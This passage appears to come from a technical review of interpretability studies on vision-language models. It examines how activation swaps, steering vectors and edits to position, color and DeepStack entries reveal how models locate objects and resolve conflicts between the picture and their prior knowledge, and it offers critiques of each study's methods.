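Cui and colleagues ran this test on five models, using three kinds of synthetic picture (colored squares, colored shapes and everyday objects) and composites of real photographs. They used 100 pairs of pictures per setting and kept only pairs where the model answered both original questions correctly. They averaged the probability of each candidate answer rather than counting flipped answers, so the curves also show partial effects.

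The same three stages appeared in every model and setting, but at different depths. The change occurred around layers 18 to 21 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-2B and layers 22 to 25 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B, so an experimenter can't reuse one model's layer numbers in another. The evidence is weakest for Pixtral-12B, which answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly and yielded 50 pairs instead of 100.

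The middle-stage result could also mean that the swap transferred the direction given in the question, rather than a position the model had worked out from the picture. The directions in the two questions differed, and the reference square was always in the middle, so "the one on the right" and "the third one" were the same square. Using the same wording in both runs would rule out this explanation.

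### Sending the model to another object

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, ran such an experiment on Qwen2-VL-7B. They gave it a picture of two objects, for example a red square and a blue circle, with a caption that described only one, "This is an image with a red square and a." The model should continue with "blue." The source picture had the same caption, but the two objects had swapped places.

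The blue circle is the object still to be described in both runs, so a swap that transfers its color leaves the answer at "blue." A swap that transfers its position directs the model to where the circle was in the source picture. The red square occupies that position in the base picture, so the answer should move toward "red." Assouel and colleagues swapped the outputs of individual attention heads at the final token and found heads with this effect mainly in layers 18 to 21. Because the captions were identical, the heads must have carried information that depended on the picture.

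In another condition, the source picture kept the red square but replaced the blue circle with a different object in the same place, so only a swap that transfers color should change the answer. The heads whose swaps changed the answer were mainly in layers 21 to 27. Together, these results support Cui and colleagues' account, in which the model first finds a place and then reads the color there.

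The researchers then edited the keys. They used pictures of four objects in a two-by-two grid and asked for the color of one of them by naming its shape. For two places A and B, they averaged the difference between the keys of objects at B and at A over many pictures, and called this difference **D**. They then made two changes to the keys **K**:

**K**_A′ = **K**_A + **D**
**K**_B′ = **K**_B − **D**

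As in Feng and Steinhardt's swaps of binding IDs in text, the averaging means that **D** mostly encodes the difference in position.

When the researchers edited layers 21 to 28, the model named the other object's color 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of places. The edit worked much less well in earlier layers alone or in all layers at once. The weaker result in all layers is a little surprising, since they include layers 21 to 28. Perhaps earlier layers use the same keys for other steps, such as finding the named shape.

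Rearranging the picture could not produce this result. If the circle and the square trade places, the circle keeps its color, so the answer to "What color is the circle?" stays the same. The edit comes after the model has located the circle but before it has read the color there. That position is then out of date, so the model reads from the wrong object.

This is strong evidence about how the model finds a color, but weaker evidence about how it represents the color itself. Like the tag swaps in text, the edit changes which object supplies the answer without changing the color represented for each object, so it doesn't make the model represent the circle as red.

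Editing position can also correct mistakes. Qwen2-VL-7B makes more errors when the objects in a picture share colors and shapes. Assouel and colleagues replaced the final token's activation at layer 18 with an average from pictures that had more distinct objects and the object to be described in the same place.

| Grid | Distinct objects | Similar objects | Similar objects, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
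| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The edit recovered about half of the lost accuracy. However, the researchers chose the replacement using the correct place, so the edit gave the model information it might have failed to work out itself. The remaining errors probably arose after that step, for example when the model read the object's features.

### Position codes on the words of a question

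The question's own words can carry information from the picture too. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, asked whether one object in a photograph was to the left or right of another. They ran each question with the photograph and with its mirror image, then copied some activations from the mirrored run into the original run at one layer. They measured the effect as

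shift = (P_original − P_edited) / (P_original − P_mirrored),

where P is the score the model gives to the correct answer for the original photograph. A shift of 0 means that the swap did nothing, and a shift of 1 means that the model answered as if it had the mirrored photograph.

Swapping the visual tokens had a large effect in early layers and almost none after the middle ones. Swapping all the text tokens showed the opposite pattern. Swapping only the words that name the objects worked in a narrow band of middle layers. This suggests that information about each object's position moves from the visual tokens to the object's name and then to other parts of the text.

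The best place to edit depends on the question as well as the feature. This may explain the apparent conflict between these results and the edits by Assouel and colleagues, which changed how the model read from visual tokens in its last eight layers. Answering "left" or "right" requires only the objects' positions, which the model can copy to the text tokens early on. To name a color, the model may have to read from the visual tokens again after finding the right location.

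Kang and colleagues also ran a control with recolored photographs instead of mirrored ones. The results ranged from about −20 to 20 on a scale whose natural limits are 0 and 1. Recoloring an object hardly changes the answer to a question about left and right, so the formula divides by a number close to zero, which makes the control hard to interpret.

To isolate the position code, the researchers placed objects in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid and recorded the activation for the object's name. They subtracted the average over all 16 cells and averaged these differences over many objects. This gives one vector per cell, which they call a *spatial ID*. To edit a position, they added one cell's spatial ID to the activation for the object's name and subtracted the spatial ID of the mirror-image cell.

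Adding a spatial ID from the right of the grid made "right" more likely, and one from the left made "left" more likely. More convincingly, the edits also changed answers about distance. Moving the edited object's spatial ID to the right made "far" more likely if the other object was on the left, and "near" more likely if the other object was on the right. A vector that simply promoted one answer word wouldn't have these opposite effects.

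The researchers then tried to reverse the answers of 11 models. Spatial IDs reversed a median of about 64% of the answers, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The difference is clear, but each question had only two possible answers, so if the edit merely made a model guess, it would still reverse about half of its answers. The results for distance are better evidence that the model uses the position code.

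The edits may also be too large. Kang and colleagues scaled each spatial ID to five times the length of the activation they were editing. They argue that subtracting the opposite ID keeps the total from growing too large. But IDs for opposite sides of the grid should point in roughly opposite horizontal directions, so subtracting one from the other would make the edit larger. Such large edits probably produce activations that no picture would, which may be why even random vectors reversed nearly a third of the answers.

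Some of the controls worked well. In LLaVA, a family of open vision-language models, horizontal edits did not change answers about "above" and "below", and vertical edits did not change answers about "left" and "right". Vertical edits did change answers about whether an object was in front of or behind another, so the model seems to confuse height with depth. Words other than the objects' names also carried spatial information. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, adding spatial IDs to the objects' names changed 81% of the answers, and adding them to the words "left" and "right" changed 48%.

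To test color, Kang and colleagues paired pictures that had the same objects in the same places but with opposite colors, then swapped the activations for individual words in the question. In their example, swapping the activations for "backpack" had no effect, but swapping those for the color words in the middle layers changed the answer. Across 100 pictures, color words had a much larger effect than other words.

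Their explanation is that each word stores a location. "Backpack" stores where the backpack is, which is the same in both pictures. A color word stores where that color is, which differs, and the model answers by checking whether the two locations match. This is plausible, but if the color word comes after "backpack" in the question, it might instead hold the result of the comparison, such as whether the backpack is that color. Either way, the swap would change the answer, and a researcher who swapped only "backpack" might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use its representation of the color.

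### Position spreads beyond the object

The position information from the vision encoder extends into the background. To map it, Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on the visual tokens for three squares to predict whether each token belonged to the left, middle or right square. They then applied the probes to the background. When the squares were in a row, the probes gave the background above and below each square the same label as the square, so the predictions formed vertical strips.

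To test whether the model uses the strips, the researchers swapped the position codes of the left and right squares without changing their colors. Suppose the base picture has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and the source picture has the reverse. The researchers replaced the base's left tokens with the source's right tokens, which also show a red square but encode it as being on the right. They likewise replaced the base's right tokens with the source's left tokens.

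The language model still receives the tokens for the red square in the slots for the left of the picture. If it relies on those slots, its answer to "Which color is on the left?" should stay "red." If it relies on the position that the vision encoder wrote into the tokens, the answer should change to "blue." Moving the squares in the picture can't distinguish these possibilities, because it changes both their slots and their encoded positions.

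When Cui and colleagues replaced only the squares' tokens, the answer did not change reliably. When they replaced the strips' tokens as well, the answer changed to the other color. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this worked at the vision encoder's output and in the language model up to layer 24.

But the strip edit is much larger. Qwen2-VL-7B represents the picture as a grid of 12 × 12 visual tokens, with 2 × 2 tokens for each square and strips 4 tokens wide. If the strips run the full height, replacing two of them changes 96 of the 144 tokens. This is close to giving the model a different picture, although the pasted tokens are real activations and the answer changed to the predicted color. The result shows that the object's tokens alone are not enough, but it doesn't identify which parts of the background matter.

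The next experiment removed the encoder's position information. The researchers replaced each square's tokens with tokens from a square of the same color alone in the middle of a picture, and replaced the background tokens with tokens from an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the questions about squares fell from 100% to 60%, where guessing would give 33%. Swapping only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer, so the language model itself had apparently computed the squares' order.

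Two of the five models behaved differently. In Pixtral-12B, swapping strips changed the answer only in layers 8 to 17, so the language model seems to construct the order with little help from the vision encoder. In Qwen3-VL-8B, editing the vision encoder's output didn't change the answer, but editing the language model from layer 1 onward did. Its DeepStack design adds more features from the vision encoder to the first few layers of the language model, and these probably restore what the edit removed.

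Cui and colleagues also tested whether the encoder represents order, such as "leftmost of three," or a fixed location in the frame. They shifted the rows of squares so that order and location would predict different colors after a strip swap. Both colors received substantial probability, so the encoder seems to represent both order and location. The language model's own representation led almost exclusively to the color predicted by order.

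Ordinary photographs that differ only in the position of one object are hard to find, so the team added the probes' position directions to all of a photograph's visual tokens, to strengthen whatever position information was there. With the best strength chosen separately for each photograph, this corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4b's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's. Random directions corrected 10% and 13%, respectively.

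These figures are too optimistic because the researchers chose the strength after seeing the answer. When they chose the strength using other photographs, the position directions corrected 22% to 38% of errors, compared with 0% to 19% for random directions. Each rate comes from only 21 to 41 errors. The position directions did better in every test, but sometimes only slightly.

### Marking an object as the one in question

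An edit can also change an answer about color by changing which objects the model takes the question to be about. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*. They put the question before the picture because these models process a sequence from left to right, so the question can affect the visual tokens only if it comes first.

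The researchers ran a model twice on the same picture, asking, for example, how many shapes were red and then how many were blue. A red heart matches the first question but not the second. Its color and shape are the same in both runs, so subtracting its activations in the second run from those in the first should remove information about them. Averaging this difference over many pictures gives a vector that marks an object as relevant to the question.

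The researchers tested this marker on counting, yes-or-no questions and questions about where objects are. In one example, Qwen was asked how many green shapes were in a picture that contained one. After the researchers added the marker to a blue cross, Qwen answered "2." In a photograph, they removed the marker from an object to the left of a bottle and added it to a wine glass on the other side. When asked to name everything left of the bottle, the model then named the wine glass.

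In Qwen, the edit changed about 60% of the counts and nearly all the answers in the other two tasks. A marker from one task usually worked in the others, although the one from the location questions did not work well for counting. Markers from the synthetic pictures also worked on real photographs.

Random vectors of the same length did worse, but they sometimes succeeded when the edit was meant to make an object disappear, for example by changing a count from 1 to 0. Destroying the object's representation could have that effect as easily as unmarking it. Song and colleagues therefore excluded any edit strength at which random vectors began to work. Getting the model to raise a count from 1 to 2 or to name the wine glass is better evidence, because damage alone is less likely to do either.

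When the model answers "2," it is probably counting the blue cross without encoding it as green, because the marker comes from many objects of different colors and probably carries little information about any of them. Asking "What color is the cross?" under the same edit would help to show whether the model now represents the cross as green. If the answer is still "blue," the edit changed the count without changing the color that the model reports.

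The question also affects how strongly the model represents color. When Song and colleagues prompted Qwen to focus on color, the object's activations moved further along the direction for its own color, and a prompt about shape did the same for shape. In another test, freezing the object's activations from some layer onward weakened the model's preference for the correct color, even when the freeze began in the last layers. Researchers who measure a color direction with one question may therefore make edits that are too strong or too weak when they use another.

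### Has anyone edited only the color?

A clean test would change only the color direction, only at the tokens that show the cube, and would also ask, as controls, about the cube's shape and about other objects. None of these studies does all of this, so none fully isolates color from the rest of an object's representation.

Song and colleagues came closest to showing where a model gets an object's color. They added a color direction to one object's tokens and measured how strongly the model preferred that object's color to the color of another object in the picture. Strengthening the object's own color increased this preference, and weakening it reduced the preference. The same edit had a much smaller effect when applied to the other object's tokens. This is good evidence that the model uses the color information at the object's own tokens. But the experiment measured only a change in preference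 between two colors already in the picture, not whether the model would name a new one.

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, did replace one color with another. They calculated a direction for each of six colors by averaging the activations for objects of that color and subtracting the overall average. To change red to blue, they applied the following formula to each visual token **h**, where **r** and **b** are the red and blue directions, each scaled to length 1:

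**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **r**)**r** + (**h** · **r**)**b**

The product **h** · **r** measures how far the token lies along the red direction. The formula removes that amount of red and adds the same amount of blue, so the edit is strongest where the picture is reddest. With this edit, Qwen2.5-VL-7B described a photograph of a red rose as showing a blue one, and the rest of its description stayed fluent and on topic. Savietto and colleagues also tested the method on 60 photographs with three models, asking for the object's color with and without the edit. Directions from averages changed the answers more successfully than directions from trained probes.

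The edit affects every visual token, not only those for the rose. In a picture with two red objects, both should turn blue. The formula also measures **h** without subtracting the overall average, so it may change tokens that contain no red. The new answer therefore shows that the model uses the color direction, but not that it represents this rose as blue.

Replacing an object's tokens with those from a recolored picture solves the problem of location but introduces other differences, including information the encoder has added from nearby patches. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives models two versions of a picture and replaces the tokens in a box around the object, which can include some of its surroundings.

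Color edits may also be weaker than edits to other features. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses the Stroop test, in which the word "red" might appear in blue letters. Edits to the color alone succeeded 37% to 41% of the time, depending on the wording of the prompt. The vectors for changing the written word were on average about twice as long as those for changing the color, and adding a color edit to a word edit made almost no difference. The written word may have a stronger effect on the answer than the color does, so a failed color edit in such a picture doesn't show that the model ignores color.

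## When the edited representation conflicts with the picture or with prior knowledge, 2026

If a photograph of an ostrich is edited to give it a third leg, a vision-language model will often still answer "2" when asked how many legs it has. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 197 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture and a version edited in this way. The model gave the right count for 138 of the ordinary pictures, and for 131 of those it gave the same count for the edited version. Rewording the question made little difference.

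When a model answers "2" for a picture edited to give a bird a third leg, the error alone doesn't show what went wrong. The model may never have encoded the third leg, or it may have encoded three legs but based its answer on something else, such as the general association between birds and two legs.

### Reading the count at every layer

To tell these apart, Zhou and colleagues trained a probe for each layer to predict a count from 1 to 9 using the activation at the question's final token. They trained the probes on other photographs, for which the model had given the correct count, then applied them to edited pictures for which the model gave the familiar count. In 49.8% of these failures, a reliable probe at some intermediate layer gave the edited count a probability above 50%. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the figure was 62.5%. In later layers, the probes again gave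 the familiar count a higher probability.

In about half of the failures, the edited count seems to have been available inside the model. In the rest, the probes found no clear sign of it, and the encoding may have failed. Even the first group is a little uncertain, because a count could pass the 50% mark at any of many layers. It would help to know how often a count shown in neither picture also passed that mark.

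A readout from one picture also includes any general preference the probe has for certain counts. The researchers removed this by comparing the two pictures in each pair. At each layer they calculated

u = s(edited picture) − s(ordinary picture),

where s is the probe's score for the edited count minus its score for the familiar one. They calculated M in the same way from the model's own output scores. If the answer depends on what the probe reads at a layer, pairs with a larger u should also have a larger M. In layers 12 to 23 of 36, an increase of one standard deviation in u went with an increase of only 0.12 in M. In layers 24 to 35, the increase was 0.88.

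A strong link in the last layers is expected, since the activations there are close to the final answer. The swaps are more informative. Zhou and colleagues ran the model on the ordinary picture and replaced the final token's activation at one layer with the activation from the edited picture. Swaps in the middle layers barely changed the output. At layer 27, the average change in the output margin rose from 0.067 to 0.223, and almost all of the increase came from that layer's attention step. At the last layer, the average change reached 0.301.

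That last number is the total effect of changing the picture, because a swap after the last layer copies the whole result. The effect is very small, multiplying the odds of the edited count relative to the familiar one by about 1.35. The swaps therefore show how the little information that affects the answer gets there, but not what happens to the rest.

They do suggest an explanation for the probe results. The jump at layer 27 came from attention, so the count that affects the answer seems to reach the final token from other tokens. The count that the probes read from the final token in earlier layers may be a separate copy that has little influence on the answer.

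Blurring pictures leaves a similar ambiguity. Zhou and colleagues blurred the pictures in 12 benchmarks in seven steps, until nobody could make out the objects' outlines. On average, Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept its original answer through all seven steps on 32% of questions. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, one model's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the answers that never changed were correct. Zhou and colleagues conclude that benchmarks reward answers that don't respond to visual detail. But a model that answers "no" whenever it can't detect the object would produce the same pattern on RePOPE. Its correct "no" answers would never change, even if it had based them on the sharp picture.

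### Giving a model two versions of one photograph

A better test makes two copies of the same information conflict. This is easy in models with the DeepStack design because their language model receives the picture at its input (the *main entry*) and again at several deeper layers (the *later entries*). Recoloring the picture changes all the entries together, as it did m and d in the toy models above. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* describes an experiment that changes them separately.

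In the original DeepStack model, the main entry carries a view of the whole picture, and the later entries carry a view with twice the resolution. In Qwen3-VL, the main entry carries the vision encoder's final output, and the later entries carry features from its intermediate layers.

The researchers made two versions of each photograph, *a* with one object colored red and *b* with the same object colored blue. At the chosen entry, they replaced the features of the visual tokens overlapping the object with

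v_a + k(v_b − v_a).

Setting k to 0 inserts the red version, and setting it to 1 inserts the blue one. Other values make the change smaller or larger. At k = 0 and k = 1, the inserted features are the encoder's real output for a real picture, so the edit avoids writing in a value that no picture would produce. Their combination with the other entries is unusual, though, because one of those entries may show the same object in a different color.

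The score compares a target query about the color of the recolored object with a control query about the color of another object in the photograph. For each, the effect E is how much the edit moves the model from "red" toward "blue." The researchers then calculated

R = E_target − E_control

for the main entry and for all the later entries together. An edit that only made the word "blue" more likely would raise both effects, and R would stay near zero. The subtraction works perfectly only if both rise by the same amount, so it is important to look at the two effects separately as well.

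### Which entry the answer follows

The main test used 64 photographs, each with two suitable objects. Recoloring each object in turn gave 128 edits, which the researchers ran on nine models. The table shows how often switching one entry from the red version to the blue version changed an answer to "blue." The other entry kept the original photograph, where the object was sometimes already blue, so some answers were "blue" from the start and couldn't change. The fourth column excludes those answers.

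| Model | Entry edited | Target answers changed | Of those that began as "red" | Control answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | Main | 6 of 128 (5%) | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| DeepStack | Later | 80 of 128 (63%) | 80 of 107 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Main | 81 of 124 (65%) | 81 of 95 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Later | 0 of 124 | 0 of 54 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Main | 93 of 126 (74%) | 93 of 107 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Later | 0 of 126 | 0 of 56 | 0 |
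| Granite Vision | Main | 24 of 128 (19%) | 24 of 77 | 1 |
| Granite Vision | Later | 34 of 128 (27%) | 34 of 92 | 0 |

DeepStack and Qwen3-VL use the same basic design, but DeepStack's answers followed the later entries and Qwen3-VL's followed the main one. The other five models, three more sizes of Qwen3-VL and two that NVIDIA developed from it, also favored the main entry. Seven of the nine models therefore belong to one family, so they are weaker evidence than seven separate results would be.

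The low control counts could be misleading because in 74 of the 128 edits, the control object was already blue, so its answer could not move toward "blue." The study therefore compares targets and controls that both began as "red" with nearly equal odds. DeepStack's later entries changed 34 of 53 such targets and none of 53 controls. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the main entry changed 40 of 52 targets and 1 of 52 controls. A general push toward the word "blue" would not produce such a difference.

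An edit can also move the score without changing any answers, as with model B above. Editing Qwen3-VL's later entries changed no answers, but it raised the score for "blue" slightly more for the target than for the control, by 0.7 in the 8B model and 1.3 in the 32B model. Editing the main entry raised the target's score by about 18 and 22, respectively.

As with other swaps of this kind, the swapped tokens in the box around the object can also carry context from outside it, and tokens outside the box may carry traces of the object's color. Because the recoloring left every other pixel unchanged, the difference between *a* and *b* must still come from the color edit. In the Qwen models, the box covered a median of 6% of the visual tokens, yet replacing those tokens changed most answers. Object color therefore seems much more local than the position codes described above, which spread into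 the background.

### Checking the place and the size of the edit

As a control, the researchers used synthetic pictures of two shapes to test whether the edit acts on the object at the edited place. They inserted the same features at either the target shape's original position or the other shape's position, then swapped the shapes and repeated both edits. If the features affect whichever object is at the edited place, swapping the shapes should change which shape each edit affects.

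| Features inserted at | Original layout | Shapes exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The target's original position | Target's answer moves | Control's answer moves |
| The other position | Control's answer moves | Target's answer moves |

The reversal occurred. The study measures it by taking R at the other position minus R at the original one, then subtracting the result for the original layout from the result for the exchanged layout. For the later entries of Qwen3-VL-32B, this came to 32.0, which matches the sum of four effects of about 8.

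The researchers had faded the shapes almost to gray everywhere except in the inserted features, so the main entry supplied very little color to compete with the edit. This may explain an effect of this size in a model whose later entries changed no answers about photographs.

The second control was for the size of the change, since one entry could win simply because its features change more when the object changes color. The researchers measured the size of the change at each entry relative to the activation it entered, then adjusted k until the sizes matched. There is no single correct way to add up changes at several later entries, so they tried both the plain sum and the square root of the sum of squares.

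Under every kind of matching on photographs, DeepStack kept its preference for the later entries, and Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B kept theirs for the main one. Granite Vision's preference for the later entries was weaker and, measured by scores, switched to the main one when the researchers matched the plain sums. On synthetic color pictures, the two Qwen models lost their preference for the main entry when the researchers reduced the main edit to the size of the later ones. When matching uses values of k above 1, the edit goes beyond the features of either picture and may produce unnatural activations.

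### Blurring one entry strengthens the other

The faded shapes suggest that an entry's influence depends on what the other entry supplies. The researchers tested this by making the main entry's picture less clear while keeping the conflicting later features the same.

The clearest example used shapes with vertical or horizontal stripes. Inserting features for the wrong stripe direction at the later entries changed 20% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers about the edited shape when the picture at the main entry was sharp, and 81% when it was mildly blurred. When the later entries didn't conflict, the model answered every question correctly with or without the blur, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown no effect of the blur.

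The blur only reduced the log odds of the correct answer from 19.6 to 18.5, but it raised the average effect of the conflicting later features from 8.8 to 27.6, which was enough to overturn most answers. The two entries must interact, because if they simply added, as the routes do in models A and B, the same later features would have had the same effect in both conditions.

Color gave a similar result. When the researchers slightly reduced the color saturation at the main entry, DeepStack, Granite Vision and both Qwen models still answered every question correctly when there was no conflict, but conflicting later features had a larger effect on all four models' scores. Other results were less consistent. Stronger blur reduced the later entries' influence on stripes in Qwen3-VL-8B. In photographs, fading the main entry increased their influence on the Qwen models' scores but changed hardly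 any answers.

A null result from a single edit can therefore be misleading. An experimenter who edited Qwen3-VL-32B's later entries only with sharp pictures would change few answers about stripes, and might conclude that the model makes little use of those entries. The same edit with a slightly blurred main entry would suggest the opposite.

### The entry that wins may not be the one the model needs

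In a conflict test, both entries supply clear but different information. In the recovery tests, the researchers blurred the picture at every entry, then restored the sharp version at only the later ones. Blurring reduced accuracy on stripes by 50 percentage points in both Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B. Restoring the later entries recovered 48 of those points in the 32B model but only 8 in the 8B model. Recovery also depended on the task, since the 32B model recovered none of the 50 points it lost on reading short text.

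Another test removed all of an entry's information by setting its features to zero or to their average over other pictures. The table gives accuracy on questions about objects' attributes in about 1,000 new photographs.

| Main entry | Later entries | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Granite Vision | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Picture | 72.5% | 72.8% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Picture | Zeros | 72.2% | 71.9% | 51.6% | 77.9% |
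| Zeros | Picture | 54.5% | 67.6% | 11.7% | 76.1% |
| Average | Picture | 50.5% | 65.4% | 69.8% | 29.4% |
| Zeros | Zeros | 31.6% | 43.2% | 1.0% | 11.5% |

When DeepStack's entries disagree, its answers usually follow the later ones, but zeroing those later entries reduces its accuracy by less than 2 points. A representation can therefore strongly influence a report even when the model could give the same report without it. Removal alone might make the later entries seem unimportant, because it only tests whether one entry can replace another. Making the entries conflict shows which has more influence when both are present.

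The results also depend heavily on the replacement. Granite Vision keeps most of its accuracy when the main entry has average features and loses nearly all of it when the entry has zeros. The reverse is true for DeepStack. Each replacement puts the model in a state that a real picture would rarely produce, so neither is a neutral way to represent missing information.

Before scoring these photographs, the researchers used the recovery results to predict which entry each model could lose without much harm. When they replaced entries with zeros, five of the six predictions held, and the one for Granite Vision failed. They can't say why DeepStack and Qwen3-VL behave differently, because the models differ in training, the resolution of their entries and the layers where the features enter.

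### A blue strawberry

A picture can also conflict with what a model learned in training. To study this, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, created Visual-Counterfact, a set of pictures that includes familiar objects in unfamiliar colors, such as a blue strawberry. They found that models often answer "blue" even when asked what color strawberries *usually* are, and they used steering vectors to move answers toward either the picture or the learned fact. Two studies in 2026 used these pictures to investigate how models resolve the conflict.

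*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by asking what color the pictured object is, so the right answer for a blue banana is "blue." The models answered with the picture's color rather than the object's usual color in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers wanted to explain the remaining cases, where the usual color prevailed.

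Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared each model's activations for the recolored picture with those for the ordinary one. The two sets differed by about the same amount whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow." They conclude that the models encode the new color even when they answer with the old one, and that the failure comes later, when the model chooses between the two, a step they call *arbitration*.

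This is plausible, and it fits the ostrich results, where about half the failures had a readable count. But the distance between activations measures any difference between the pictures, not only color. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would better test whether the distance reflects color. They also report that the gap between the two answers' scores at the last layer predicts how often a model succeeds. That correlation is nearly guaranteed, because they define success by which of those two scores is higher.

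### What a swap of every token can show

For the causal test, the researchers ran a model on the picture of the ordinary yellow banana, saved the activations at one layer, and pasted them into a run on the picture of the blue banana. They compared four versions of this swap on 100 pictures for each of nine models.

| Tokens replaced | Answers that changed from the picture's color to the usual color |
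|---|---|
| All tokens | 60% to 84% |
| Visual tokens only | 51% to 84% |
| Text tokens only | 0% to 2% |
| Final token only | 0% to 1% |

A successful swap of all tokens' activations doesn't show that the chosen layer has a special role in the conflict. Later layers depend only on the activations they receive, so replacing all the activations at any one layer should make the rest of the computation identical to the run on the yellow banana, at least up to the first word of the answer.

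The answer "yellow" is also ambiguous, because yellow is both the usual color of a banana and the color in the picture that supplied the pasted activations. The swap gives the model a visual representation of a yellow banana, and the model answers "yellow." This is good evidence that answers follow visual representations, but it doesn't show that learned knowledge has taken over.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues stress that none of the 900 swaps moved an answer from the usual color to the picture's color, and they interpret this as a one-directional effect. But they pasted activations only from ordinary pictures, where both the picture and prior knowledge favor "yellow," so nothing in those activations would push the answer toward "blue." Pasting activations from the blue banana into the run on the yellow one would properly test the other direction.

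In most of the models, replacing the visual tokens alone produced nearly the whole effect. In Qwen2-VL-7B, however, replacing all the tokens changed 82% of answers, replacing only the visual tokens changed 57%, and replacing only the text tokens changed none. The text tokens apparently hold some of the color information too, but it affects the answer only once the visual tokens no longer conflict with it.

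The researchers also conclude that swaps at the final token don't work in vision-language models, which seems too general. Their published examples for Qwen2-VL-7B use layer 18, but Cui and colleagues found that the final token of that model doesn't hold the color until about layer 23, so there was probably no color there to swap yet.

### Changing the question instead of the picture

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, kept the picture the same and changed the question. They showed five models a blue strawberry and asked either what color this strawberry is or what color strawberries usually are. When asked about the usual color, the models were right 92% to 96% of the time with an ordinary picture, but only 18% to 56% of the time with a recolored one. In most of their errors, they named the color in the picture.

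They then swapped the final token's activation between the two questions, in both directions and at every layer. They used only pictures for which the model had answered both questions as intended, which left between 73 and 212 of the 467. Activations from the question about the strawberry in the picture could turn "red" into "blue" 3 to 19 layers earlier than activations from the other question could turn "blue" into "red." Lietzow and colleagues take this to mean that the picture's color is the default answer, which prior knowledge has to override later.

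The researchers next looked for the attention heads responsible and found a small group that had strong effects when swapped. Setting these heads' outputs to zero at the final token changed most answers about the usual color but very few about the picture. These heads may bring in the learned fact. But the researchers had chosen heads that behave differently under the two questions, so the heads might instead carry the instruction to answer about strawberries in general. Without that instruction, the model would just describe the picture.

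As a check, the researchers also chose heads by keeping the question fixed and changing the picture. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed when they set each group of heads to zero.

| Model | Heads chosen by changing the question: "usually" answers | Same heads: answers about the picture | Heads chosen by changing the picture: "usually" answers | Same heads: answers about the picture |
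|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

The evidence that vision is the default is weaker than the first analysis suggests. Lietzow and colleagues point out that even the largest effect on answers about the picture, 40.6%, is well below the 68% to 96% in the first column of results, and they conclude that both analyses support vision as the default. But those figures come from different groups of heads. Among the heads chosen by changing the picture, the pattern reverses in three of the five models, and answers about the picture are more fragile. The evidence still shows that a few heads matter a great deal for answering the "usually" question.

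When the researchers repeated the procedure on pictures with conflicts that don't involve color, such as a snowplow clearing sand, they found most of the same heads, so the heads aren't specific to color. Setting the heads to zero changed 38% to 59% of the answers based on prior knowledge and 4% to 14% of those based on the picture. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five models, though these tests used only 17 to 33 pictures per model.

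### Where the two accounts disagree

Both studies found that a model can have information about the picture's color and still give another answer, although its answer usually matches the picture rather than prior knowledge. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues focus on the minority of cases where the model answers "yellow" to a plain question about a blue banana, while Lietzow and colleagues focus on a question that asks for the usual color, to which the model instead gives the color in the picture.

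| | Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Lietzow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between the two runs | The picture | The question |
| Direction of the swaps | Ordinary picture into recolored picture | Both directions |
| Effect of swaps at the final token | Almost none, at one layer per model | Strong in later layers |
| Failure to explain | Prior knowledge beats the picture | The picture beats prior knowledge |

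They probably disagree about the final token because they tested different layers. Zhou and colleagues, who changed the picture as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did, also found that swaps at the final token had an effect only in later layers.

The two studies also differ on where to intervene. Lietzow and colleagues locate the important heads mostly in the second half of the network, while Nooralahzadeh and colleagues got their best results near the beginning. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues calculated the average difference between activations for recolored and ordinary pictures and added it to every token. Adding it at layer 3 of InternVL2 raised accuracy on recolored pictures from 83.6% to 87.0%, a net gain of 10 answers out of 293. Adding it at layer 26, where the picture's color normally overtakes the object's usual color, made almost no difference. They report the best of five layers for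 each model, so the gains may be slightly inflated. The objects had many different new colors, so the added vector probably doesn't encode any one of them. It may make the model give more weight to whatever color is in the picture.

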